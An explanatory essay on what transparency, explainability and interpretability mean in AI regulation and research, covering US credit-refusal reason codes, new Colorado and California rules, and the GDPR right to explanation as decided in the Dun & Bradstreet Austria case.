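# Transparency, explainability and interpretability: legal rights and research programs

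## What transparency, explainability and interpretability mean to lawmakers, researchers and the public

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Much of that software relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision procedure from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. What people want from such systems is usually called transparency, explainability and interpretability, which roughly mean information about the systems, reasons for their outputs, and some understanding of how they work. Lawmakers have put these words into statutes and treaties, and researchers use them for technical properties of models, but the two groups often mean different things by the same word.

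Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the application a low score. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right and what she could change before she applies again. A financial regulator is concerned mainly with the system's effect across thousands of applicants, and wants to know whether it unlawfully refuses some groups and what the bank tested before using it. The bank's engineer suspects a fault and wants to find and fix the part of the computation that lowered the score. The applicant and the engineer need such different explanations that neither could use the other's. The expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI allowed for this in its transparency requirement. As PANELFIT, a European project on data protection in research, describes that requirement, an explanation should suit the expertise of the person who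 gets it, "layperson, regulator or researcher".

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs are a good fit for past cases, such as loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Some formulas are still easy to read after training. Lipton (2016) reported in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

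Logistic regression amounts to a points table. In an invented example, every applicant starts at 2.0, loses 0.8 for each late payment, loses 1.0 if debts exceed 40% of income, and gains 0.5 if their accounts are more than five years old on average. An applicant with two late payments, high debts and old accounts scores 2.0 − 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a score s into an estimated probability of repayment, in this case 47.5%, so a bank that requires at least 50% would refuse the loan. With one fewer late payment, the score would be 0.7 and the probability about 67%. The applicant, the regulator and the engineer can all work from the same four point values.

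A neural network stacks layers of such sums. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a nonlinear function to it, and passes the result on. The effect of a late payment therefore depends on everything else in the application. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that large networks have millions or even billions of weights. Their size makes them hard to understand, and so does the way they are trained. Engineers choose the number of layers and units beforehand, but the structure that determines the output forms during training, and often nobody knows how it gets from input to output.

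*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses "black box" both for models too complicated for a human to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. These two problems need different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over a secret points table, which the recipient can then read. If the model were instead a billion weights, the company could comply with the same order, but the recipient would learn almost nothing from reading them.

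Researchers have developed methods, called post-hoc explanation, that account for a complicated model's output after the fact. These include LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input contributed, and counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result. The field that builds such methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes relying on post-hoc explanation when the stakes are high and calls for models that people can read instead. One strong argument for readable models is that an explanation drawn from their own workings is true to the decision by design, whereas a post-hoc account can distort what caused it, as Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) note in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*.

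Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. Gyevnar and colleagues write that it usually loses some. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and criticizes most practitioners for never trying to build a readable alternative. Lipton worries instead about giving up predictive power, and in medicine better care, to reassure people who dislike new methods. Rudin's advice to use readable models looks practicable for credit scoring, which has a few dozen meaningful inputs. It offers little help with frontier language models, because nobody has a readable model that does the same work.

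A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type. Under Lipton's strictest test, a person must be able to take the inputs and weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A points table with ten thousand rows fails this test, and so does a deep enough decision tree. Even a short table can be misleading. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

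### One decision or the whole system

The sum that produced −0.1 is a local explanation because it accounts for one output. The points table is a global explanation, since it describes how the model treats everybody. With a readable model, anyone who has the table can work out each case.

The global view catches faults that accuracy tests miss. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive. Test scores based on the same records would have counted the predictions as correct, but a doctor who read the model's rule about asthma would have questioned it.

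With neural networks, local explanations do not add up to a global one. Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect its classification, may look very different after a single pixel changes. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the decisive region but does not explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers found the explanation in units inside the network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. This finding let them predict how other labels would affect CLIP's classifications.

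Kästner and Crook distinguish global explanations from a more demanding kind of account, one that explains how a model's parts work together. A chart of how one input affects the output on average counts as a global explanation in the XAI literature, but it falls far short of such an account. Mechanistic interpretability seeks one by trying to identify the components inside a network, including groups of components called circuits, that cause its behavior.

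### What the definitions say, and where they collide

A common reference in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the output given the system's purpose. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why". In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) had defined transparency much more narrowly, tying it to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST is now revising the framework again.

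The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states, uses "how" and "why" the opposite way from NIST. The *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI treaty defines explainability as the capacity to give understandable explanations of why a system produces an output, and interpretability as the ability to understand how it does so, including its internal workings. The same paragraph also describes interpretability as how far people can understand the outputs, which is closer to NIST's definition. *Transparent AI* (2025), a Canadian white paper by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, likewise uses interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision.

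Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act treats explainability as one part of transparency and leaves it undefined. The recital says transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers (the organisations that use a system) what it can and cannot do, and telling affected persons about their rights. The passage restates the expert group's non-binding principles of 2019. Recitals are not binding on their own, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the binding articles.

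The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires that high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A bank clerk can interpret a score of 47.5% in this sense by knowing what it means, how often such scores are wrong and when to distrust them, without knowing what happens inside the model.

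Lipton had described the confusion among researchers years before. Researchers often called their models interpretable, but few defined the term. Lipton concluded that it covers several distinct ideas and sorted them into two groups. The first is transparency, which concerns how the entire model, its parts or its training algorithm works. The second is post-hoc explanation, which covers other information the model can give its users. A system can offer explanations without being transparent, as people do when they explain their decisions even though nobody can read the mechanism in their brains.

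| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Information is available: "what happened" | The mechanisms: "how" | The output's meaning for its user: "why" |
| Council of Europe | Openness and clarity about the system and its governance | Why the system gave this output | How the system reaches its outputs |
| EU AI Act | Traceability, explainability and several duties to inform | One part of transparency, undefined in recital 27 | In Article 13, whether a deployer can make sense of an output |
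| Lipton | How the model works | Mostly post-hoc: what else the model can tell | No single meaning |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | In law, a means to other ends; in XAI, a property of the algorithm | The system supplies an explanation with its output | A skilled user can follow the model unaided |

These differences can cost money. A city might buy a system under a contract that requires it to be "interpretable". Under NIST's definition, the supplier may well comply by writing a few sentences, since NIST advises that describing why the system made a prediction can often address risks to interpretability. Under the research definition, the supplier would have to make the system's internal workings understandable, which nobody can yet do in full for a large neural network.

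The blogger stresstestingreality, in *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*, criticizes NIST for treating a technical limit as a problem of documentation and communication. That is a fair criticism of the passage on interpretability, but the same post acknowledges that NIST's division has a rationale, because developers need to know the mechanism to fix things and users need to know what an output means for them. The Council of Europe's drafters are more candid about the limit, conceding that the precise path to an outcome is often inaccessible "even to those who design or deploy" the system.

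Legal texts also use "interpretability" in conflicting ways. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, although the treaty's commentary uses "interpretability" for a system's internal workings and the Act is concerned with whether a deployer can interpret the system's output.

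*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) finds that the terms still have no universal definition and calls for the law to draw explicit boundaries. Its own proposal shows how hard this is, since it defines transparency as internal mechanisms that people without a technical background can access and understand, a standard no large neural network would meet. Gyevnar and colleagues also want clear definitions, but they trace the problem to a difference in purpose. Lawmakers want transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding a company accountable, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as a goal in itself and as a property of the algorithm alone. An engineer can therefore fully meet the technical goal without serving the legal purpose.

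The public hears "transparency" used in more than one sense. An Estonian human rights guide for general readers, inimoigustegiid.ee, describes it as the principle that humans should be able to understand how AI systems work. Its example is a job applicant who learns that the employer uses AI in the selection. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain how the system works.

Most of this usage fits a three-part division. Transparency means making information available, explainability means giving a person an understandable account of an output, and interpretability means the degree to which people can understand a model's own workings. The AI Act's use of "interpret" is an exception.

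### Four questions to ask of any explanation

Since the labels are unreliable, it is safer to look at what a law or method actually delivers.

1. **Who receives the explanation?** The instructions that Article 13 requires go to the bank and never need to reach the applicant. Expertise matters as well. For Gyevnar and colleagues a simple linear model is interpretable, because a skilled user can follow it, but not explainable on its own, because its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

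2. **What is explained: a decision, a system or a mechanism?** "Your two late payments led to the refusal" concerns a decision. "We use a model trained on ten years of repayment records" concerns a system. A trace of the internal units that lowered the score concerns a mechanism. Organisations can easily answer a request for one of these with another, and the reply may be true in every word.

3. **What can the recipient do with it?** EU law was about to give people a way to contest automated decisions when Lipton wrote, and Lipton drew the consequence that a useful explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, with some way of changing the decision if they are. An applicant can dispute two late payments with bank statements. She can do nothing with "our model considers many factors".

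4. **Who can check that it is true?** Lipton asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing", and noted that people give plausible false reasons too, as when admissions officers credit "leadership" and the real ground is race or sex. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that the provider of an AI system usually decides what outsiders see, with no external check on its accuracy. Comparing methods does not settle the matter, since different XAI methods can give very different explanations of the same data. Expert judgment is a weak safeguard as well: Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which specialists trusted explanations that matched what they already believed, whether or not these described the model correctly. In the loan case the applicant can verify that she paid late twice. Whether those payments moved the score is something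 the engineer can test, by changing the entry and running the model again, and the regulator can test it only with access to the model.

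## Reasons for refusing credit in United States law

Lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants an explanation since the 1970s. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply with it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues the regulation and an official commentary on it. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a model evaluates the application.

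### What a lender has to tell the applicant

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell her that she has a right to request them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve journal Consumer Compliance Outlook. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific and the principal ones. The lender cannot say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in the earlier example therefore could not just tell its applicant that her estimated probability of repayment was 47.5% and that it lends at 50%.

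The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a reason for refusal, for example, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, because that is the stage the applicant failed.

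A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in a refusal, with up to four key factors that lowered it (five in some cases). Lenders cannot reuse that list to satisfy ECOA, because it explains only the score, and ECOA entitles the applicant to know why the lender refused the loan.

The commentary is much less strict about how much the lender must write. It sets no number of reasons, though it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Most people will guess that correctly, but they may guess wrong about a factor such as the age of a car. A lender might treat an old car as a sign of little money, or a new one as a sign of other debts.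 In practice the applicant gets a few short phrases, which the industry calls reason codes.

### How a lender draws reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard is a points table like the one in the earlier loan example. To identify which factor was the principal reason for a refusal, the lender needs more than the scorecard and has to compare the applicant's points with someone else's.

The commentary describes two methods for choosing which reasons to report. In both, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from a reference group's average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The reference group is applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score in the first method, and all applicants in the second.

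Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a passing score of 90. An applicant earns 10 points for her payment history, 20 for her level of debt and 30 for the age of her accounts. Her total is 60, so the lender refuses her credit.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 30 | **20** | 22 | 12 |
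| Level of debt | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | **15** |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 35 | 5 | 36 | 6 |

Given the same file, scorecard and decision, a lender using the first method would give payment history as the main reason, while a lender using the second would give her level of debt. Applicants in this example generally have rather poor payment histories, so her 10 points for payment history are less unusual among all applicants than among those who only just got a loan.

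Neither lender has told her anything false. The commentary accepts both methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results, and does not require the lender to disclose which reference group it used. The difference matters less if the notice lists two reasons, because both lenders would then name payment history and debt. It matters more when a scorecard has twenty factors and the notice has room for four, because the choice of reference group can then determine whether a factor is listed. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the reference group.

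### The circulars on complex models

The subtraction works because each factor on a scorecard has its own points. A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to produce reasons, such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The lender has no guarantee that the method describes the model correctly.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. On that reading, a lender cannot use the complexity of its model as a defence, and if it cannot find out the reasons, it cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

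A second circular, issued in 2023, says that reasons which are too broad or vague break the law, according to the text posted by Compliance Alliance, a bankers' compliance group. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common grounds for refusal, and a lender that just ticks the closest one may break the law. For instance, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not the form's broader "insufficient credit references". This is compatible with the commentary's acceptance of bare phrases like "length of residence", because the lender must be exact about which factor it used but still does not have to explain how that factor worked.

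The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a library entry from the National Consumer Law Center, records the withdrawal and refers readers to the Center's paper on the "continued vitality" of the 67 documents. The phrase seems fair for these two circulars because they set out how the Bureau read the law, while the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change.

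Applicants can no longer cite a current statement from the Bureau that explicitly addresses complex algorithms. An argument about an opaque model now has to start from the general wording of the regulation and its commentary. That wording is still strong, because it is hard to see how a lender could "accurately describe the factors actually considered" without knowing what they were.

### Colorado extends the duty beyond credit

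From 1 January 2027, two states will apply similar duties to decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care as well as loans. Colorado's law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in these fields, insurance and essential public services. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the legislature dropped impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relied on disclosure instead. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start.

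According to the official summary of the law, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the deployer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. The person can then ask for the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected, and request a review by a human. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 must normally give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court.

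Explaining a tool's role in a decision does not necessarily explain the reason for the decision. An employer could truthfully write that software produced a score and that the score counted as much as the interviewers' marks, and the candidate would still not know why she was rejected. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the state's draft rules of August 2026, would address this by borrowing from Regulation B. They would require employers to state the principal reasons specifically, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.

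The draft goes further than federal law in some respects. If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of conclusions about her socioeconomic status, drawn from her job history and where she lives, and must tell her so in the notice. If a reason rests on a risk score, the deployer must disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of damaging an apartment. Some other examples are much less detailed, such as "health condition information", which the draft treats as specific enough even though most patients would still have to guess the reason.

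The draft also addresses opaque models by treating a deployer as noncompliant if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply the reasons behind an individual result. Colorado was thus proposing a binding rule roughly equivalent to the guidance the CFPB had withdrawn fifteen months earlier, and extending it to employers and landlords.

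For a refused loan, however, the draft leaves the federal standard in place and treats the ECOA notice as still required. A lender that sends this notice need only add details of the automated system and the applicant's rights under state law. The stricter requirements on inferences and scores would apply to decisions for which the lender doesn't send the notice. The draft's example is a bank that sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections after predicting, partly from her location, that she is unlikely to pay.

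These details may change. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and had not yet issued final rules when it held a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) opposed giving people their scores on request, arguing that someone could use the scores to work out a company's model. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups objected that deployers could use the draft to evade responsibility.

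Under the October draft, a tool is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw's best point is that this would also cover a careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, but an applicant cannot show what influenced the reviewer, whereas the business can keep records of the review. The draft lets the business use such evidence to rebut the presumption, which puts the burden on the side that has the evidence.

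### California asks for an account of the process

California's rules under its consumer privacy act are narrower than Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, compares the two regimes. The California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Such a review would not necessarily take a business outside Colorado's law.

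The information available to a Californian also differs from a list of reasons. Before using the system, the business must tell her which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output it is, and what part a human plays. Afterwards, she can ask how the system processed her information, including the parameters and the output, and how the business used that output to reach its decision. The business must also let her opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

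She could learn more from this than from a reason code, because it covers how her data led to the result. A lender with a scorecard could answer well by showing her the points. For a neural network, "parameters" could mean the weights, which would be useless to her, or the main factors and their rough importance, which would resemble reason codes and raise the same doubts about how the business chose them.

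### Whether reason codes help applicants

The CFPB's commentary states that a fifth reason would not help applicants, but it cites no evidence for this and does not report whether applicants act on the first four. The case for reason codes therefore depends mostly on how applicants could use them.

Stated reasons are most useful when the lender has its facts wrong. If a notice gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason and the applicant has never missed a payment, she knows what to dispute. The commentary supports this use by requiring lenders to give the actual reason. For example, a lender that refuses someone over delinquent debts cannot merely report that it consulted her credit file.

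Reason codes are weaker as advice. The applicant in the scorecard example has 60 points and needs 90. Suppose the lender names payment history and she improves it until she matches the applicants who barely passed. She gains 20 points, reaches 80, and the lender refuses her again. Under the second method, if she raised both payment history and debt to the average of all applicants, she would still have only 87. In the notice, the lender need not tell her the passing score, how many points each factor is worth, or even in which direction to change it. She can improve some factors, such as length of residence, only by waiting.

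She also cannot confirm that the lender picked the right factors, since she has neither the scorecard nor the reference averages. A bank examiner with both could repeat the subtraction in minutes. If the lender used a neural network, the examiner would have to test the model and the method that produced the reasons, which is a much larger job.

Regulation B requires a lender to explain a refusal but not to reconsider it. The Colorado law combines the explanation with a right to correct the data and a human review, although deployers must provide the review only where it is commercially reasonable. The right to correction covers facts but not predictions or scores. An applicant could have a wrongly recorded late payment removed, but she would have to ask for the review to contest the score that the software computed from it.

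## The European right to an explanation and the Dun and Bradstreet case

American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The European Union imposes a similar duty through data protection law. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU, so the same provisions apply to loans, phone contracts and drivers' accounts on ride-hailing apps. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those provisions entitle anyone to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract for 10 euros a month, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held that they do.

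### What the GDPR provides

In the GDPR's vocabulary, the person whom the data describe is the "data subject", and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller". The relevant wording, as reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), comes to this:

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When a controller collects data from the person or obtains them elsewhere | Notice of any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and its likely consequences |
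| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | The same information, in the same words |
| Article 22 | When a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to it, with three exceptions and some safeguards |
| Recital 71 | In the same cases | The safeguards of Article 22 and "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not list an explanation among these safeguards, and only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions one. Articles 13 to 15 are binding and require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but that phrase could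 mean either an account of why a particular person was refused or a general description of the system.

### The dispute over the wording

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the argument with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought such an explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the prediction, for example which features mattered most.

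Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the regulation gives people only a limited right to be informed. They argued that a controller has to give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so those notices can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it as requiring no more. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital.

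Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that information is meaningful only if it helps the recipient use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also denied that one can neatly separate the system from the decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who understands the system and knows the input can work out the decision. This is true of a points table but less persuasive for a neural network, where a general description of the system does not help explain the individual result.

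In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation was worth pursuing. They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, and that a right exercised by one person at a time is poorly suited to addressing harms to whole groups. The available technical methods also might not produce the kind of explanation the law seemed to require. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply even if nobody complains, such as impact assessments and designing systems with data protection in mind.

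### When a score is itself the decision

A credit agency could try to avoid all these duties by arguing that it only computes and sells a score, and that the bank or shop that buys the score makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, took this position after a bank refused a loan to a woman SCHUFA had scored. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA told her the number and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

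The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that an agency that computes a score automatically is taking an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. Otherwise, the applicant could ask only the bank, which usually does not know how the agency computed the score, and the agency would not have to tell her.

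Under this ruling, the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The score may not count as a decision if a loan officer considers it as one item among many, but it does if a shop's software rejects everyone below a cut-off.

### A refused phone contract

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with the applicant, called CK in the court papers. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had rated her credit standing too weak for a payment of 10 euros a month. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It lost in October 2019, and that judgment became final.

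Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Suppose a score is the plain average of three factors, each worth 0 to 100 points. An applicant with 90, 80 and 100 points scores 90, and an applicant with 20, 10 and 30 points scores 20, although the weighting is equal in both cases. CK needed to know how many points the company gave her for her age or her address, and she could not work that out from the phrase "equal weighting".

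The information was probably also wrong. The score the company disclosed indicated that CK had very good credit, yet the operator had refused her because of the company's rating. In its request to the Court of Justice, the Vienna administrative court considered it highly probable that the company had given the authority and the federal court a false account (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

The case reached the Vienna court because the city, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 judgment, declined to do so. The city held that the company had already explained enough, although it had disclosed nothing further since losing. Under Austrian law an enforcement order must say exactly what the debtor has to do, and a penalty accrues daily until it complies. The court therefore had to turn "meaningful information" into a list of definite acts, and it appointed a university professor to draw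 one up. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the ages at which the points change.

With these four items, CK could have recalculated her own score. She could not have confirmed that the formula was the one the company had used, because a company can invent any number of formulas that give the right score for one person. The expert therefore added a test in which the company would list the scores it had computed with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, at least 100 in all, and document each in the same way. The company could instead ask the court to pick a smaller sample of at least 25.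 It would have to justify any score that the formula did not reproduce, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its systems.

The Vienna court was inclined to order all of this. First it asked the Court of Justice how much of it the GDPR required.

### What the Court decided about the explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the main purpose of the right to information under Article 15(1)(h) is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), and that they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

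In paragraph 57 the Court drew on recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the mechanism works and its result for the person concerned. This favours Selbst and Powles on the central question, because the recital helps to interpret a binding article, and that article covers individual decisions the controller has already taken. Wachter and colleagues were right about the limits, since the judgment concerns only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

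Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The word "actually" matters because the company was suspected of having described a different calculation.

The Court then held in paragraph 59 that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending an applicant a billion network weights would therefore not comply. In paragraph 60 the Court cited guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, under which controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria but need not disclose the full algorithm.

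The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula. This affects the expert's list, which was built around a formula, but does not rule it out, because the expert had asked for a simple formula with every value in it explained.

According to paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, and the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain. The English text of that paragraph mentions only *which* data, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". The press release's wording fits paragraph 58 better, since a list of inputs would hardly explain a procedure.

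The Court's most practical suggestion is in paragraph 62. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. With such a counterfactual explanation, the bank in the earlier loan example could tell its applicant that with one fewer late payment, her estimated probability of repayment would have been about 67% instead of 47.5%, and it would have approved the loan. She would learn more from this than from an American reason code. The Court did not require counterfactual explanations or say how a company should compute them.

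Paragraphs 63 to 65 deal with the contradictory scores. CK's right to check that the data about her are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and is separate from her right to an explanation. If the company withheld the profile it actually supplied to the operator, she can demand it. If that profile differs from the favourable one, the company must explain the difference and how it arrived at the actual result. Paragraph 66 gives the formal answer in the same terms as paragraph 58.

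### What happens when the company pleads a trade secret

Austrian data protection law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business or trade secret. In paragraphs 67 to 76 the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Data protection is not an absolute right, and under recital 63 controllers should respect other people's trade secrets and copyright in software, but this should not lead them to refuse all information. The interests must therefore be weighed in each case, and a national legislature cannot fix the outcome in advance.

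A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person asking for the explanation gets to see. The Court of Justice took this procedure from its 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which allowed a national court to examine personal data itself before deciding whether the other party should have them.

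This helps CK considerably, because the company can no longer end the matter by asserting secrecy. The Vienna court had also asked what minimum information she must receive if only a judge sees the secret part, an arrangement it called a "black box". The Court of Justice set no minimum, so what she receives depends on how the competing interests are weighed.

### Who checks the explanation, and what if nobody can read the model?

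The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can find out whether it is true. It feared that the right would otherwise be useless, because any controller could supply false information. The Court of Justice answered this question and two others together with its definition of an explanation. Under that definition, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, but CK gets no means of confirming that it has done so. The Court neither endorsed nor rejected the test on 100 comparison scores.

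The trade secret procedure partly solves this problem. The comparison scores are other people's data, so a court or an authority could require the company to disclose the scores to it, even if CK never sees them. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. Either body could therefore run the expert's test. But the judgment does not require them to, and someone who receives a plausible but false explanation may never suspect that it needs testing. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company's explanation contradicted the refusal.

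The other difficulty is what "procedure and principles" could mean for a large neural network. The expert assumed that the company could state its calculation as a simple formula, and the Court did not have to consider a model that nobody could describe that way. There are two ways to apply the Court's phrase to such a model.

On a strict reading, a lender that cannot say what its network does with an applicant's data cannot describe the procedure "actually applied". Complexity is no excuse, so the lender would be in breach whenever it relied on the network for a decision of this kind. This reading would be close to the position the American consumer bureau took in its 2022 circular and later withdrew.

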